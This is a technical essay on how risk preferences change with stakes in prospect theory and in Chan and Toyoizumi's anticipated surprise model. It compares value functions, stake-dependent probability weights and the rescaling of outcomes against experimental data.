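The certainty equivalent (CE) is smaller than the prize, so the slope is negative if the value function's elasticity falls as the outcome grows. For a long shot, the CE is a small fraction of the prize, so the elasticities at the CE and at the prize can differ more. Prospect theory can thus produce a steeper magnitude effect at low probabilities even though its probability weights don't depend on the stakes. The noisy-perception account of Khaw and colleagues explains the same pattern by assuming that people pay less attention to unlikely prizes.

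### Exponential and logarithmic curves

Two one-parameter curves have falling elasticity. For gains, the normalized exponential function is

v(x) = (1 − e^(−cx))/c,

and the normalized logarithmic function is

v(x) = log(1 + cx)/c,

where log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by c gives both curves a slope of 1 at zero, so they are almost straight for small sums, and their elasticity starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The parameter c has a unit. If it is 0.001 per dollar, then 1/c is $1,000, which is roughly where the curve begins to bend noticeably. Changing dollars to cents without also dividing c by 100 would change every prediction.

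The exponential curve has a ceiling of 1/c and flattens much sooner than the logarithm, which has no ceiling. At an outcome of 1/c, the exponential's elasticity is 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the logarithm. At ten times that outcome, the exponential's elasticity is below 0.001, while the logarithm's is still 0.38.

For the gamble in Markowitz's series, whose EV is x, the logarithmic curve gives, with w short for w(0.1),

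CE = [(1 + 10cx)^w − 1]/c.

The table shows the resulting CE/EV ratios and those for the exponential curve and a power function with an exponent of 0.88, the median among Tversky and Kahneman's participants. The weight is 0.186 throughout, and c is 0.001 per dollar for both curves.

| Sure sum x | Prize 10x | Power | Logarithmic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | 1.48 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
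| $100 | $1,000 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 1.48 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | 1.48 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| $1 million | $10 million | 1.48 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

With the power function, the gamble is worth 0.186^(1/0.88), or about 0.148, times the prize at every stake, so this person would turn down a sure $1 million for the gamble. With the logarithm, the preference reverses when the sure sum reaches about $285. That agrees with Markowitz's informal survey, but the bottom row doesn't look like human behavior. With the logarithm, this person would sell a one-in-ten chance of $10 million for about $4,500. With the exponential curve, the price would be $206, and would stay there for any larger prize.

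The slope of the logarithmic ratio is close to zero at a sure sum of $1, −0.23 at $100, and −0.77 at $1 million. The same curve has a slope of only −0.09 for a 90% chance of $1,000, which illustrates how the effect weakens at high probabilities.

Choosing a smaller c doesn't solve the problem at high stakes, because the ratio depends only on the product of c and x. If c is divided by 100, the ratio of 0.14 in the $10,000 row applies to $1 million instead, where it is low but perhaps not absurd. But the ratio in the $100 row then applies to $10,000, so the ratio would be almost the same for a few dollars as for a few hundred. That contradicts the experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues, in which the ratio was much lower for a prize of €100 than for one of €10. The logarithm reproduces both of their averages with a c of 0.032 per euro and a weight of 0.186, but with those values a one-in-ten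 chance of €10 million is worth about €300.

In a 2014 article, Scholten and Read fitted prospect theory with each curve to Markowitz-type choices. The logarithm fit better overall than the exponential and better reproduced the pattern of preferences. Scholten and Read could not reliably estimate the power-function version. The exponential's ceiling is a handicap in such data because the curve has to bend early to capture people's caution at moderate stakes, and larger sums then add almost nothing to its value.

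### Do stakes change the decision weights?

The natural way to add a magnitude effect to prospect theory is to let the value function's elasticity fall as outcomes grow, but people might also weight probabilities differently when more money is at stake. In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) let both the value function and the probability weights vary with the stakes, and found that the effect came from the weights.

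In 2005, 153 students in Beijing each valued 28 gambles over gains, half with outcomes of 4 to 55 yuan and half with outcomes of 65 to 950 yuan. An hour's work paid about 16 yuan, and the average student had about 700 yuan a month to spend. Each student was paid the result of one small-stakes and one large-stakes decision.

Each gamble had two outcomes above zero, which is important for telling curvature and weights apart. With a power function and a single prize, the CE is w(p)^(1/a) times the prize, so a flatter curve and a lower weight can have the same effect. A second nonzero outcome gives information about the curve that doesn't come through the weight alone.

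For small gains, the estimated exponent of the value function was 0.467. It would have to fall at high stakes to account for the greater caution, but it rose by 0.047, with a standard error of 0.158. The probability weighting curve was clearly lower for large gains. The published estimates imply that the weight on a 10% chance is 0.39 for small gains and 0.30 for large ones. The weight on a 50% chance drops from 0.57 to 0.49, and the weight on a 90% chance from 0.72 to 0.69.

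This shift came entirely from the larger of two groups of students. A statistical model sorted about 73% of the students into a group with strongly curved probability weighting and about 27% into one that came close to maximizing expected value. The smaller group behaved the same way at both levels of stakes, so an average weighting curve would overstate the magnitude effect for that group and understate it for the other.

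Fehr-Duda and colleagues found no comparable shift for losses. They had given students money in advance to cover any loss, which they acknowledge may have hidden an effect. For gains, they suggest that disappointment grows faster than elation as stakes rise, which would lower the weight on winning.

This conclusion is uncertain because a badly chosen value function can make the weights appear to shift when they don't. The person with the logarithmic curve in the table gives a one-in-ten chance a weight of 0.186 at every stake. An analyst who assumes a power function with an exponent of 0.88 would need weights of 0.23 at a sure sum of $1, 0.17 at $100 and 0.08 at $1,000 to explain that person's prices. The analyst would report that large stakes make the person pessimistic about the odds, when the apparent change comes only from assuming the wrong curve.

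Fehr-Duda and colleagues tried to guard against this by giving the power function a separate exponent for large stakes. Scholten and Read object that this is a crude substitute for falling elasticity, since elasticity remains constant on either side of a sudden jump. The analysis also uses both the changing exponent and the changing weights to explain the same data. They would prefer to compare two complete models, one with falling elasticity and fixed weights and the other with constant elasticity and changing weights. Fehr-Duda and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve, the expo-power function, which applies the exponential formula to a power of x, and obtained the same result.

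### The shift under a logarithmic curve

Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, repeated the analysis with the logarithm. In their first experiment, 47 students in an economics class at the University of Reading valued chances of 10%, 50% and 90% of winning between £10 and £200. The analysis excluded two students who gave inconsistent answers. Two of the 47 later played one of their choices for real money.

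The students became more cautious as the stakes rose at all three probabilities. Whatever the prize, they were risk seeking at 10% and risk averse at 90%. Only at 50% did they switch, from risk seeking at £10 to risk averse at £200. A switch at 50% requires that people give that probability a weight above 0.5, and the fitted weight was about 0.59.

The experiment also shows why neither a utility curve nor decision weights are enough on their own. On average, students valued a one-in-ten chance of £200 at about £43, more than twice its expected value, and a 90% chance of £20 at £16.80, a little less than its expected value. If people used undistorted probabilities, as Markowitz assumed, the utility curve would have to be still convex beyond £40 to explain the first answer, but already concave below £20 to explain the second. A model with only decision weights also fails, because the weights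 would have to drop as the stakes rise. That model still fitted the data much better than Markowitz's did, because the students' attitudes changed more with the odds than with the prize.

With both functions in the model, the logarithm fitted best and the exponential came second. The power function fitted no better than a straight line. Bouchouicha and Vieider then let the weights differ between prizes below £60 and prizes of £60 or more, but kept a single value function for all prizes. If the value function accounts properly for the effect of stakes, the two sets of weights should agree. The table shows the weight their estimates imply for an even chance.

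| Value function | Prizes below £60 | Prizes of £60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The power function reproduces the Beijing result, with a large and statistically significant drop in the weight. With the logarithm, the drop almost disappears. The evidence that it disappears completely is weaker, because the estimate is imprecise, with only 45 usable participants. The parameter that lowers the weighting curve rises by 0.214 with the power function and by 0.035 with the logarithm. The 95% interval for the logarithm runs from about −0.12 to 0.19, which includes the rise of 0.125 found with the exponential.

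For the second experiment, Bouchouicha and Vieider recruited 51 students and used imaginary prizes and losses of £200 to £100,000. They excluded the ten students who contradicted themselves in at least one list of choices, a much higher share than in the first experiment. The remaining students became more cautious as the prizes grew. When the chance of winning was 10%, they went from risk seeking to roughly risk neutral, so even a £100,000 prize did not produce Markowitz's full reversal to risk aversion. Their attitudes to losses showed no clear trend, and the estimated value function for losses was nearly a straight line.

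The logarithm again fitted gains best, though its advantage over the exponential was small. Whether it removed the shift in weights depended on where the researchers divided small stakes from large ones. There was no significant shift when they drew the line just above £2,000, but the shift returned when they compared £200 and £400 with everything larger. The implied weight on an even chance then fell from 0.48 to 0.40, and that on a 90% chance fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The weighting curve became flatter as well as lower, so the students distinguished less between odds when the prizes were large.

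In this experiment, no single value function with fixed weights accounted for how the stake effect varied across probabilities. The slope formula allows the effect to vary with the odds, but a curve that matches the fall in the CE/EV ratio at one probability also determines the fall at the others. The money was imaginary and many answers were inconsistent, so it is hard to know whether the remaining mismatch would appear in a better experiment.

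### Why the separation matters

Prospect theory uses the value function for outcomes and the weights for probabilities. Economists call this separability. It lets a researcher estimate the weights from one set of gambles and the value function from another, then predict choices for untested combinations of prizes and odds.

If weights can depend on stakes in any way, the theory loses this power. For gambles with a single prize, one could assume that value equals money and set the weight for each combination of odds and prize to CE/X. That would fit any set of prices perfectly but predict nothing about a new gamble. A useful theory of stake-dependent weights must therefore specify how the weights change with the stakes.

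A model in which probability weighting depends on the stake must also define the stake for gambles with several outcomes. Suppose a ticket offers a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $1 million. A person might weight both chances as they would in a large gamble, or weight the chance of the small prize as if it stood alone. Models that assume separability don't need this definition, because they use the same probability weighting function whatever the prizes are.

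Stake-dependent weights can also give a better gamble a lower value. Fehr-Duda and colleagues used one set of weights for outcomes up to 55 yuan and another for outcomes of 65 yuan or more. If the weights switched at exactly 65 yuan and the exponent stayed at 0.467, a one-in-ten chance of 60 yuan would be worth about 8 yuan, and a one-in-ten chance of 65 yuan only about 5. The researchers used the two sets to detect a change and did not propose them as a rule of behavior. But even if the weights change smoothly with the stakes, they must never fall faster than the value of the prize rises.

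According to Fehr-Duda and colleagues, Tversky and Kahneman suspected that weights might depend on the size of outcomes but doubted that the gain in accuracy would justify the extra complexity. The Reading experiments support trying a different value function first, because the logarithm has as many parameters as the power function and removed most of the apparent change in weights in the experiment with real money. The change that remains in the second experiment may require weights that depend on stakes, but it is smaller than a power function would suggest.

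Bouchouicha and Vieider point out that a good fit is not enough to establish separability. Under separability, the value of £20 should be the same whether £20 is the best outcome of a small gamble or the worst outcome of a large one. Few of the experiments on stakes include enough gambles of both kinds to check this. The check would be especially relevant to a model that rescales outcomes, because the value of a sum in such a model depends on the other outcomes in the gamble.

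### One curve for pennies and fortunes

The power function has remained the usual choice despite its scale invariance. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) fitted 256 combinations of value functions, weighting functions and rules for random error to experimental choices, and recommended a power value function. Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, mention two later comparisons of their own that also favored it. These comparisons estimated parameters for each individual, whereas Bouchouicha and Vieider estimated one set for the average participant, so the results don't conflict directly. Such comparisons are also a poor test of elasticity unless the stakes vary widely. Over a narrow range, a power function can approximate almost any smooth curve, so it will look adequate until someone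 uses it to predict choices at much larger stakes.

Balcombe and Fraser keep the power function for large sums and modify it for small ones. For gains, they divide it by a term that fades as the outcome grows:

v(x) = x^a / (1 + h e^(−sx)).

h sets the size of the modification and s sets how quickly it fades. The elasticity starts at a, rises over a middle range, and then returns to a. Preferences can reverse where the elasticity is falling, and at large stakes the curve becomes scale invariant again. The added flexibility improved the model's performance on their data, which included gains, losses, and mixed gambles.

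With a at 0.65, h at 2, s at 0.01 per dollar and the usual weight of 0.186, this curve gives a CE/EV ratio in Markowitz's series of 1.50 at a sure sum of $10 and 1.40 at $100. The ratio falls to 0.75 by $1,000 and stays there. A one-in-ten chance of $10 million is therefore worth about $750,000, a far more believable price than the logarithm's $4,500. At a sure sum of $1, however, the ratio is only 0.82, so the person is risk averse for the smallest gains, where most people like to gamble. A larger s would confine this region to stakes of a few cents, but the later reversal to risk aversion would also happen at smaller stakes.

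The logarithm raises a different difficulty, because the estimates of c from Bouchouicha and Vieider's first and second experiments differ by a factor of about 1,300, far more than their margins of error can explain. In the first experiment, c was 0.016 per pound, so the curve began to bend at around £60. In the second, they divided every outcome by £100,000 before fitting the curve. That estimate converts to about 0.000012 per pound, which moves the bend to around £80,000. An even chance of £100,000 would be worth less than £5,000 with the parameters from the first experiment and about £35,000 with those from the second.

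Different participants or the switch to imaginary money may explain some of the gap, but the largest prize was also 500 times as large. The gap is much smaller when c is measured against the largest prize in each experiment, at 3.2 in the first and 1.2 in the second. The students may have judged each sum partly by comparing it with the others they saw that day. If so, a value of c estimated in one experiment is a poor guide to choices over a very different range of stakes.

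## Why the anticipated surprise model overreacts to stakes

People may judge a sum of money partly by comparing it with other sums. Chan and Toyoizumi include such a comparison in their model, which assumes that a person imagines each outcome of a gamble and compares it with the gamble's expected value (EV). A one-in-100 chance of $100 has an EV of $1, so winning would be a pleasant surprise of $99 and losing a disappointment of $1.

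The surprise z of an outcome x is x − EV. The model transforms it as follows:

δ(z) = z^α if z is zero or more, and δ(z) = −k|z|^α if z is negative.

The exponent α is above 1, so the effect of a surprise grows faster than its size. With α at 1.6, doubling a surprise roughly triples its effect. The factor k is also above 1, so a disappointment counts k times as much as a pleasant surprise of the same size. The anticipated surprise D is the average of δ(z) over all outcomes, weighted by their stated probabilities.

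### Long shots without probability weights

Chan and Toyoizumi (2021) deliberately left a probability weighting function out of their model. In the first draft of *A decision-making model with anticipation of surprise for explaining 'irrational' economic behaviors*, they warn that a model with both a value curve and probability weights can easily overfit one particular task. They also cite evidence that people's subjective probabilities vary a great deal with context. They use expected value as the reference point partly because dopamine neurons respond to the difference between a reward and its expected value.

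For a single prize x with probability p, a winner ends up (1 − p)x above the EV and a loser ends up px below it. The anticipated surprise is therefore

D = p[(1 − p)x]^α − k(1 − p)(px)^α = x^α × s(p),

where s(p) = p(1 − p)^α − k(1 − p)p^α.

With a long shot, winning is far above the EV and losing is barely below it. Because α is above 1, the rare large surprise outweighs the many small disappointments, and D is positive. With a likely prize, the rare large surprise is the disappointment, so D is negative. The sign changes at

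p = 1/(1 + k^(1/(α−1))).

If k were 1, people would be risk seeking at any probability below one half, which is far too high a threshold. With k at 3 and α at 1.6, the values Chan and Toyoizumi use in their illustrations, the threshold is about 0.14.

*A multi-stage anticipated surprise model with dynamic expectation for economic decision-making* (Chan and Toyoizumi, 2024) applies D only when options have nearly equal expected values, in which case the person picks the option with the higher D. This rule reproduces people's usual risk attitudes at high and low probabilities, for both gains and losses, but at intermediate probabilities it implies risk aversion for both.

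The model also covers gambles with several stages. At each stage, the person compares the new expected value with the previous one, and the surprises add up. Experienced blackjack players who hold 16 points against a dealer's 10 usually stand, although drawing another card is slightly better on average. If the odds are treated as equal, prospect theory predicts no preference here, because both options give the same win or loss with the same probabilities.

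In the anticipated surprise model, drawing differs from standing because a player who survives the draw has higher hopes of winning. Suppose the player survives the draw 38.5% of the time and then wins 60% of the time, which gives the same 23% chance of winning as standing. For a $1 bet, D is −0.21 for standing and −0.76 for drawing. Drawing has the lower D because a win comes as two moderate surprises, which count for less than one large one, and losing after surviving the draw is more disappointing than losing after standing.

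With some assumptions about how people group unlikely outcomes, the model can also reproduce the Allais paradox, in which people's preference for a sure prize disappears once both options are risky. Chan and Toyoizumi speculate from this and a similar puzzle that k lies between 2 and 3 for most people, and α between 1.2 and 1.8. They did not fit either parameter to data on single-stage gambles.

In this form, the model predicts no magnitude effect in choices. Multiplying every outcome by m multiplies the D of both options by m^α, so the same option still has the higher D. The overreaction to stakes comes from the next step, which was added to compare options with different EVs.

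### From surprise to money

In the 2025 extension, the utility of a gamble is

U = EV × g(D).

The function g should equal 1 when there is no surprise, exceed 1 when D is positive, and lie between 0 and 1 when D is negative. A sure sum involves no surprise, so its utility is the sum itself. U is therefore measured in money and equals the certainty equivalent (CE), so g(D) is the ratio CE/EV.

For negative surprise, Chan and Toyoizumi use g(D) = 1/(1 + k₂|D|). For zero or positive surprise, the latest version of the paper prints g(D) = k₁D, which violates the paper's own conditions. It gives g(0) = 0, so a sure $100 would be worth nothing, and with k₁ at 2 the ratio would stay below 1 until D passed 0.5. The slip doesn't affect the main results, which involve only negative surprise, but it matters for long shots. The natural correction, g(D) = 1 + k₁D, meets all the conditions. All the figures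 below use it, with k₁ and k₂ both at 2 as in the paper's illustrations.

Chan and Toyoizumi restrict their main analysis to gains and set every reward to 1. They warn that the equations can give erratic predictions outside these conditions. With a prize of 1, the results look reasonable, since a coin toss for $1 is worth 30 cents and a 90% chance of $1 is worth 62 cents.

The trouble starts when the prize grows. For a one-in-100 chance, s(p) is about 0.008, and the model gives these values:

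| Prize | EV | D | CE/EV ratio | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.01 | 0.008 | 1.02 | $0.01 |
| $10 | $0.10 | 0.32 | 1.6 | $0.16 |
| $100 | $1 | 12.6 | 26 | $26 |
| $1,000 | $10 | 503 | 1,006 | $10,063 |

In the last row, the model predicts that the person would pay about $10,000 for a small chance of winning $1,000. The CE exceeds the prize once the prize is above about $235. Nobody would pay more for a ticket than it could win, so the model is wrong for these larger prizes, whatever people's typical attitudes to risk.

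The next table gives the CE at other odds.

| Prize | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.62 |
| $10 | $2.33 | $0.18 | $0.46 |
| $100 | $538 | $0.05 | $0.12 |
| $1,000 | $210,000 | $0.01 | $0.03 |

In the model, a coin toss for $100 is worth about 5 cents, less than a coin toss for $1. As the prize grows, the coin toss's value peaks at about 33 cents, when the prize is $1.78, and then falls towards zero. The person would therefore give up a coin toss for $1,000 to get one for $2. In the $100 row, a 10% chance is also worth far more than a 90% chance of the same prize.

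All these errors arise because the EV grows in proportion to the stakes, while D grows with their 1.6th power and g converts D into a multiplier for the EV. For a large prize x with negative surprise, the CE is roughly proportional to x/x^1.6, which shrinks as x grows. For a large prize with positive surprise, it is roughly proportional to x × x^1.6, so a tenfold rise in the prize multiplies the CE by almost 400.

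Lowering α would weaken this reaction, but it would also remove most of the risk seeking that the model predicts for long shots. With α at 1.2 and k at 3, the person is risk seeking only for chances below one in 244. With α at 1, D is negative at all probabilities between 0 and 1. The model relies on the exponent to explain why people buy lottery tickets, but the exponent also makes its predictions so sensitive to the size of the prize.

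### Dollars and cents

A one-in-100 chance of $1 is worth about 1 cent if the modeler enters the prize as 1 dollar, but 26 cents if the modeler enters it as 100 cents. The same change of units lowers the value of a coin toss for $1 from 30 cents to about a twentieth of a cent.

When changing dollars to cents, one must divide k₁ and k₂ by 100^1.6, or about 1,585, to get the same answer. A value of 2 for these parameters is therefore meaningless without a unit. Chan and Toyoizumi did not need to state one because they set every reward to 1.

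Any model with a magnitude effect needs some amount of money that separates small stakes from large ones, so needing a unit is not a fault in itself. The logarithmic value function uses its parameter c for this. A good choice of c gives the logarithm a useful range, but a comparable choice is hard to find here. Suppose the modeler measures money in hundreds of dollars. A coin toss for $100 is then worth a plausible $30, but the person would never pay more than about $33 for a coin toss, however large the prize. At a prize of $10, the person is almost risk-neutral, with a CE/EV ratio of 1.0004 for a one-in-100 chance and 0.98 for a coin toss, so the model barely produces the risk attitudes it was meant to explain.

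### The wrong direction for long shots

Chan and Toyoizumi say the model is too sensitive to stakes, producing far more extreme magnitude effects than people show. This is a fair description only for probabilities above 0.14, where the model's CE/EV ratio falls as stakes rise, as it does in experiments, but much too fast. Below 0.14, the model's ratio rises with stakes, whereas in experiments it falls, and generally falls most for unlikely prizes.

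In the experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues, the ratio for a 10% chance fell from 1.66 to 0.96 when the prize rose from €10 to €100. In the model, with amounts in euros, it rises from 2.3 to 54. A smaller k₁ would reduce the second figure, but no positive k₁ would make the ratio fall as the prize grows. The paper proposing the model notes that larger rewards make people more averse to risk, which is the opposite of what its formula implies for long shots.

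On logarithmic scales, the slope of the ratio against the prize is

α × k₁D/(1 + k₁D)

when D is positive. It starts near 0 for tiny prizes and approaches 1.6 for large ones. When D is negative, the slope is −α × k₂|D|/(1 + k₂|D|), which approaches −1.6. A slope below −1 means that the CE itself falls as the prize grows, which is why the larger coin tosses are worth less than the smaller ones. Khaw and colleagues' pricing experiment produced slopes between 0 and −1 at every probability.

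Chan and Toyoizumi point to a huge spike in utility at small probabilities in their series of gambles with an expected value of 1, which implies that people would spend huge sums on lottery tickets. With their parameters, a one-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 is worth $121, and a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million is worth nearly $8,000.

The CE/EV ratio rises to 121 almost entirely because the prize is larger. A one-in-1,000 chance of $1 has a ratio of only 1.002.

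### Stakes never reverse a preference

The model cannot reproduce the reversal in Markowitz's series with any choice of α, k, k₁ and k₂. If every outcome of a gamble is m times as large, so is its EV, and so is the difference between each outcome and the EV. Raising those differences to the power α gives

D(new) = m^α × D(old).

Since m^α is positive, D keeps its sign. The CE/EV ratio is above 1 when D is positive and below 1 when D is negative, so someone who prefers a gamble to its expected value at one stake prefers it at every stake. The proof holds for gambles with any number of outcomes, as long as the EV is positive.

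For the one-in-ten gambles in the series, the model implies risk seeking at every stake. It values a one-in-ten chance of $10 million at about $5 quadrillion. For coin tosses, it implies risk aversion at every stake, but most of Scholten and Read's participants gambled when the stakes were small and refused when they were large.

The fixed sign depends on the power function. Chan and Toyoizumi chose it for simplicity and say that other convex functions would not qualitatively change their results. That may be true of the results in their paper, but not of the effect of stakes. The function z²/(1 + z) is also convex, but its elasticity falls from 2 towards 1 as z grows. If this function transforms surprises and k is 3, D for a one-in-ten chance is positive for prizes below about 3.3 units of money and negative for larger ones, so the preference reverses as Markowitz described.

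This doesn't fix the model, because with k₂ still at 2, the person never values the one-in-ten chance at more than half a unit, and its value eventually falls as the prize grows. A different curve can correct the direction of the effect, but it leaves the problem that g turns an amount that grows with the stakes into a multiplier.

### Losses and bets with an expected value near zero

Chan and Toyoizumi identify two more failures, both caused by multiplying by the EV. When a gamble has a negative EV, a pleasant surprise makes g larger and the utility more negative, so the person dislikes the gamble more. A disappointment makes g smaller, so the person dislikes the gamble less.

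For example, a 1% risk of losing $100 has a D of about −46. The model implies that a person would pay only about 1 cent to avoid this risk, although its EV is −$1. For a 95% risk of losing $100, D is positive, and the model implies that the person would pay about $6,850 to avoid it. Both predictions are the opposite of people's usual attitudes to such losses. The 2024 version, which compares D alone, has the right sign in both cases.

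When the EV is exactly zero, the utility is zero whatever the surprise. Chan and Toyoizumi give the example of a coin toss to win or lose $1. D is −1, so the person expects the toss to be disappointing on balance, but under the model they are indifferent to it. Chan and Toyoizumi cite experimental evidence that people generally reject such bets.

The fault extends to bets with an EV near zero. Because g is always positive, the utility has the same sign as the EV, so the person accepts every bet with a positive EV and rejects every bet with a negative one. A coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 has a D of about −1,700, yet the person accepts it because its utility is a small fraction of a cent above zero.

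The model's prediction can also depend on whether the modeler subtracts the price of a ticket from its outcomes. A one-in-100 chance of $100 is worth $26 in the model, so the person should buy it for $2. If the modeler instead describes the purchase as a 1% chance of gaining $98 and a 99% chance of losing $2, the differences from the EV stay the same, and so D does too. But the EV is now −$1, the utility is about −$26, and the person refuses. Rescaling the outcomes first, as the paper suggests, would remove the negative amounts as well as the large ones.

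## Rescaling outcomes to the range from 0 to 1

The anticipated surprise model gives sensible answers when a gamble pays either 0 or 1, so Chan and Toyoizumi suggest converting every gamble to that scale before computing its utility. For a gamble whose lowest outcome is L and whose highest is H, full rescaling has four steps:

1. Subtract L from every outcome.
2. Divide each result by the range, R = H − L. The worst outcome is now 0 and the best is 1, while the probabilities stay the same.
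3. Compute the utility u of the rescaled gamble.
4. Multiply u by R and add L.

The result is the certainty equivalent (CE) of the original gamble:

CE = L + R × u.

Chan and Toyoizumi illustrate this with a coin toss to win or lose 1. Subtracting the lower outcome, −1, from both outcomes gives 0 and 2, and dividing by the range of 2 gives 0 and 1. With their usual parameters, an even chance of 1 has a utility of 0.301. The CE of the original toss is therefore 2 × 0.301 − 1, or −0.398, so the person would pay about 40 cents to avoid tossing for $1. Chan and Toyoizumi consider this figure quite plausible. Without rescaling, the model implies that the person is indifferent between tossing and not tossing.

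A sure amount has a range of zero, so the second step would divide by zero. The modeler should skip the procedure and set the CE to the amount itself. This is consistent with how the procedure treats other gambles, because as a gamble's outcomes get closer together, R × u approaches zero and the CE approaches L. The range should exclude any outcome with a probability of zero, even if the experimenter lists it.

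The third step requires a utility on the same scale as the rescaled outcomes. Chan and Toyoizumi's utility is already on that scale, since the utility of a sure amount is that amount. In most other models, the modeler has to use the CE of the rescaled gamble as u. With a value function of x^0.88, for example, this means raising the gamble's value to the power 1/0.88. Without this conversion, the shape of the value function would not affect the result for a gamble with a single prize, because the model would evaluate the function only at 0 and 1.

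### What rescaling repairs

In the surprise model, the four steps reduce to one formula. Subtracting L doesn't change the differences between the outcomes and the expected value (EV), and dividing by R divides the anticipated surprise D by R^α. The CE is therefore

CE = L + (EV − L) × g(D/R^α).

The original formula was EV × g(D). The table compares the two formulas, again with α = 1.6, k = 3, and k₁ = k₂ = 2.

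| Gamble | EV | CE without rescaling | CE with full rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000 | $1 | $121 | $1.002 |
| Coin toss for $100 | $50 | $0.05 | $30.12 |
| Coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 | $5 | Just above $0 | −$36.74 |
| 1% risk of losing $100 | −$1 | −$0.01 | −$6.41 |
| 95% risk of losing $100 | −$95 | −$6,850 | −$94.78 |

The first two rows improve because D/R^α has no unit. Entering the prizes in cents multiplies D and R^α by the same number, so g stays the same. A huge prize can no longer inflate g either, because the range grows with the prize. In Chan and Toyoizumi's series of gambles with an EV of 1, the spike at long odds disappears. The model also undervalues the gambles in the middle of the series less severely. It now values an even chance of $2 at 60 cents, up from 33.

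The other rows improve because g now multiplies EV − L, the distance between the expected value and the worst outcome. That distance is positive for every gamble that isn't a sure thing, even if the EV is zero or negative, so a pleasant surprise always raises the CE above the EV and a disappointment lowers it below the EV. The model also predicts the same choice whether or not the modeler subtracts the price of a ticket from its outcomes. A one-in-100 chance of $100 is worth about $1.02, so the person turns down a $2 ticket under either description.

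Rescaling turns a rare loss into a very likely gain. If a person has a 1% chance of losing x, adding x to both outcomes and dividing by x gives a 99% chance of 1. The utility of that gamble is 0.936, so the CE is 0.936x − x, or about −0.064x. The person would pay 6.4 times the expected loss to avoid the risk. The original formula missed this aversion to rare losses. For a 1% chance of losing $1,000, the price is $64, well within the range of $11 to $255 that Scholten and Read calculated from their illustrative curves. When the chance of loss is above about 86%, the model predicts mild risk seeking, which also matches people's usual attitudes.

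The model treats rare gains very differently from rare losses. A 1% chance of winning x is worth about 0.0102x, less than 2% above its EV. The distance between the EV and the worst outcome, which g adjusts, is only 0.01x for the rare gain but 0.99x for the rare loss. The rare loss also has a larger anticipated surprise, because its unlikely event is a disappointment and disappointments count three times as much.

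### Why no magnitude effect survives

Full rescaling removes the magnitude effect from any utility model. Suppose someone multiplies every outcome of a gamble by a positive number m and then adds a constant c. The lowest outcome changes from L to mL + c, and the range changes from R to mR. An outcome x becomes mx + c, and its rescaled value is

[(mx + c) − (mL + c)]/(mR) = (x − L)/R,

the same as before. The utility model receives exactly the same rescaled gamble, so it returns the same u. The new certainty equivalent is

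CE(new) = (mL + c) + mR × u = m × CE(old) + c.

The proof requires only that the model always gives the same u for the same rescaled gamble. When c is 0, the CE is then proportional to the stakes, so the model is scale-invariant. For one-in-ten gambles, the rescaled surprise model has a CE/EV ratio of 1.03 at every stake. It values Markowitz's one-in-ten chance of $10 million at about $1.03 million, which is far less absurd than the original $5 quadrillion, but it still predicts that the person prefers the gamble to a sure $1 million.

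When m is 1, the proof shows that adding a constant to all outcomes adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent. A coin toss between $0 and $2 is worth 60 cents, so one between −$1 and $1 is worth −40 cents and one between −$2 and $0 is worth −$1.40, each 40 cents below the expected value. Rescaling also prevents a model from treating losses differently because they are below zero, since the lowest outcome always becomes 0.

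The next table applies full rescaling to three models and gives the CE/EV ratio for a one-in-ten chance of a single prize. The power and logarithmic models use the same decision weight as before, 0.186. The power function has an exponent of 0.88, and the ordinary logarithm has a c of 0.001 per dollar.

| Model | $10 prize | $1,000 prize | $100,000 prize | Any prize, after full rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
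| Power | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Logarithmic | 1.85 | 1.38 | 0.14 | 1.38 |
| Anticipated surprise | 2.3 | 2,100 | 3.3 million | 1.03 |

Rescaling leaves the power function's result unchanged because the function was already scale-invariant and the lowest outcome was already 0. The logarithm loses the falling elasticity that modelers choose it for. Its parameter c can no longer be an amount per dollar, because every gamble now runs from 0 to 1. The table sets c to 1, which reproduces the ordinary logarithm's ratio for a $1,000 prize. Setting c to 10 would give a ratio of 0.56 at every stake, the ordinary ratio for a $10,000 prize. The modeler therefore picks one stake at which the logarithm describes people well and applies its ratio to every stake.

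### Dividing by a fixed amount

Dividing every outcome by a large fixed sum, such as the person's wealth, and multiplying the result back at the end leaves any magnitude effect in place. If wealth is $50,000, this only measures money in units of $50,000, and doubling the prize still doubles the number that enters the model.

With this divisor, the surprise model values a 1% chance of $1 million at about $29,000, nearly three times its expected value. It values a 1% chance of $100 million at about $3 billion, 30 times the prize. Valuations still explode, but at larger stakes, and the person becomes almost risk neutral at ordinary stakes.

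When Bouchouicha and Vieider divided outcomes by £100,000, the fitted logarithmic utility function still implied more caution at larger stakes. Dividing outcomes by wealth can be a useful way to represent a rich person and a poor person responding differently to the same prize, but both can still respond to a change in the stakes.

Rescaling removes the magnitude effect only if the divisor grows in proportion to the stakes, as the range does. For gains, the highest prize or the expected value would also work as a divisor. But adding a constant to every outcome would still change the model's predictions unless the lowest outcome were subtracted first.

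### Constant risk aversion

Economists had already studied the property that full rescaling creates. In *Constant risk aversion*, Safra and Segal (1998) use that term for preferences between two gambles that stay the same when someone adds the same constant to all their outcomes or multiplies them all by the same positive number. The proof above implies that every fully rescaled model has this property. The converse is also true, since rescaling a model that already has the property leaves its CEs unchanged. A modeler can therefore test a model for constant risk aversion by fully rescaling it. If any of its CEs change, the original model did not have the property.

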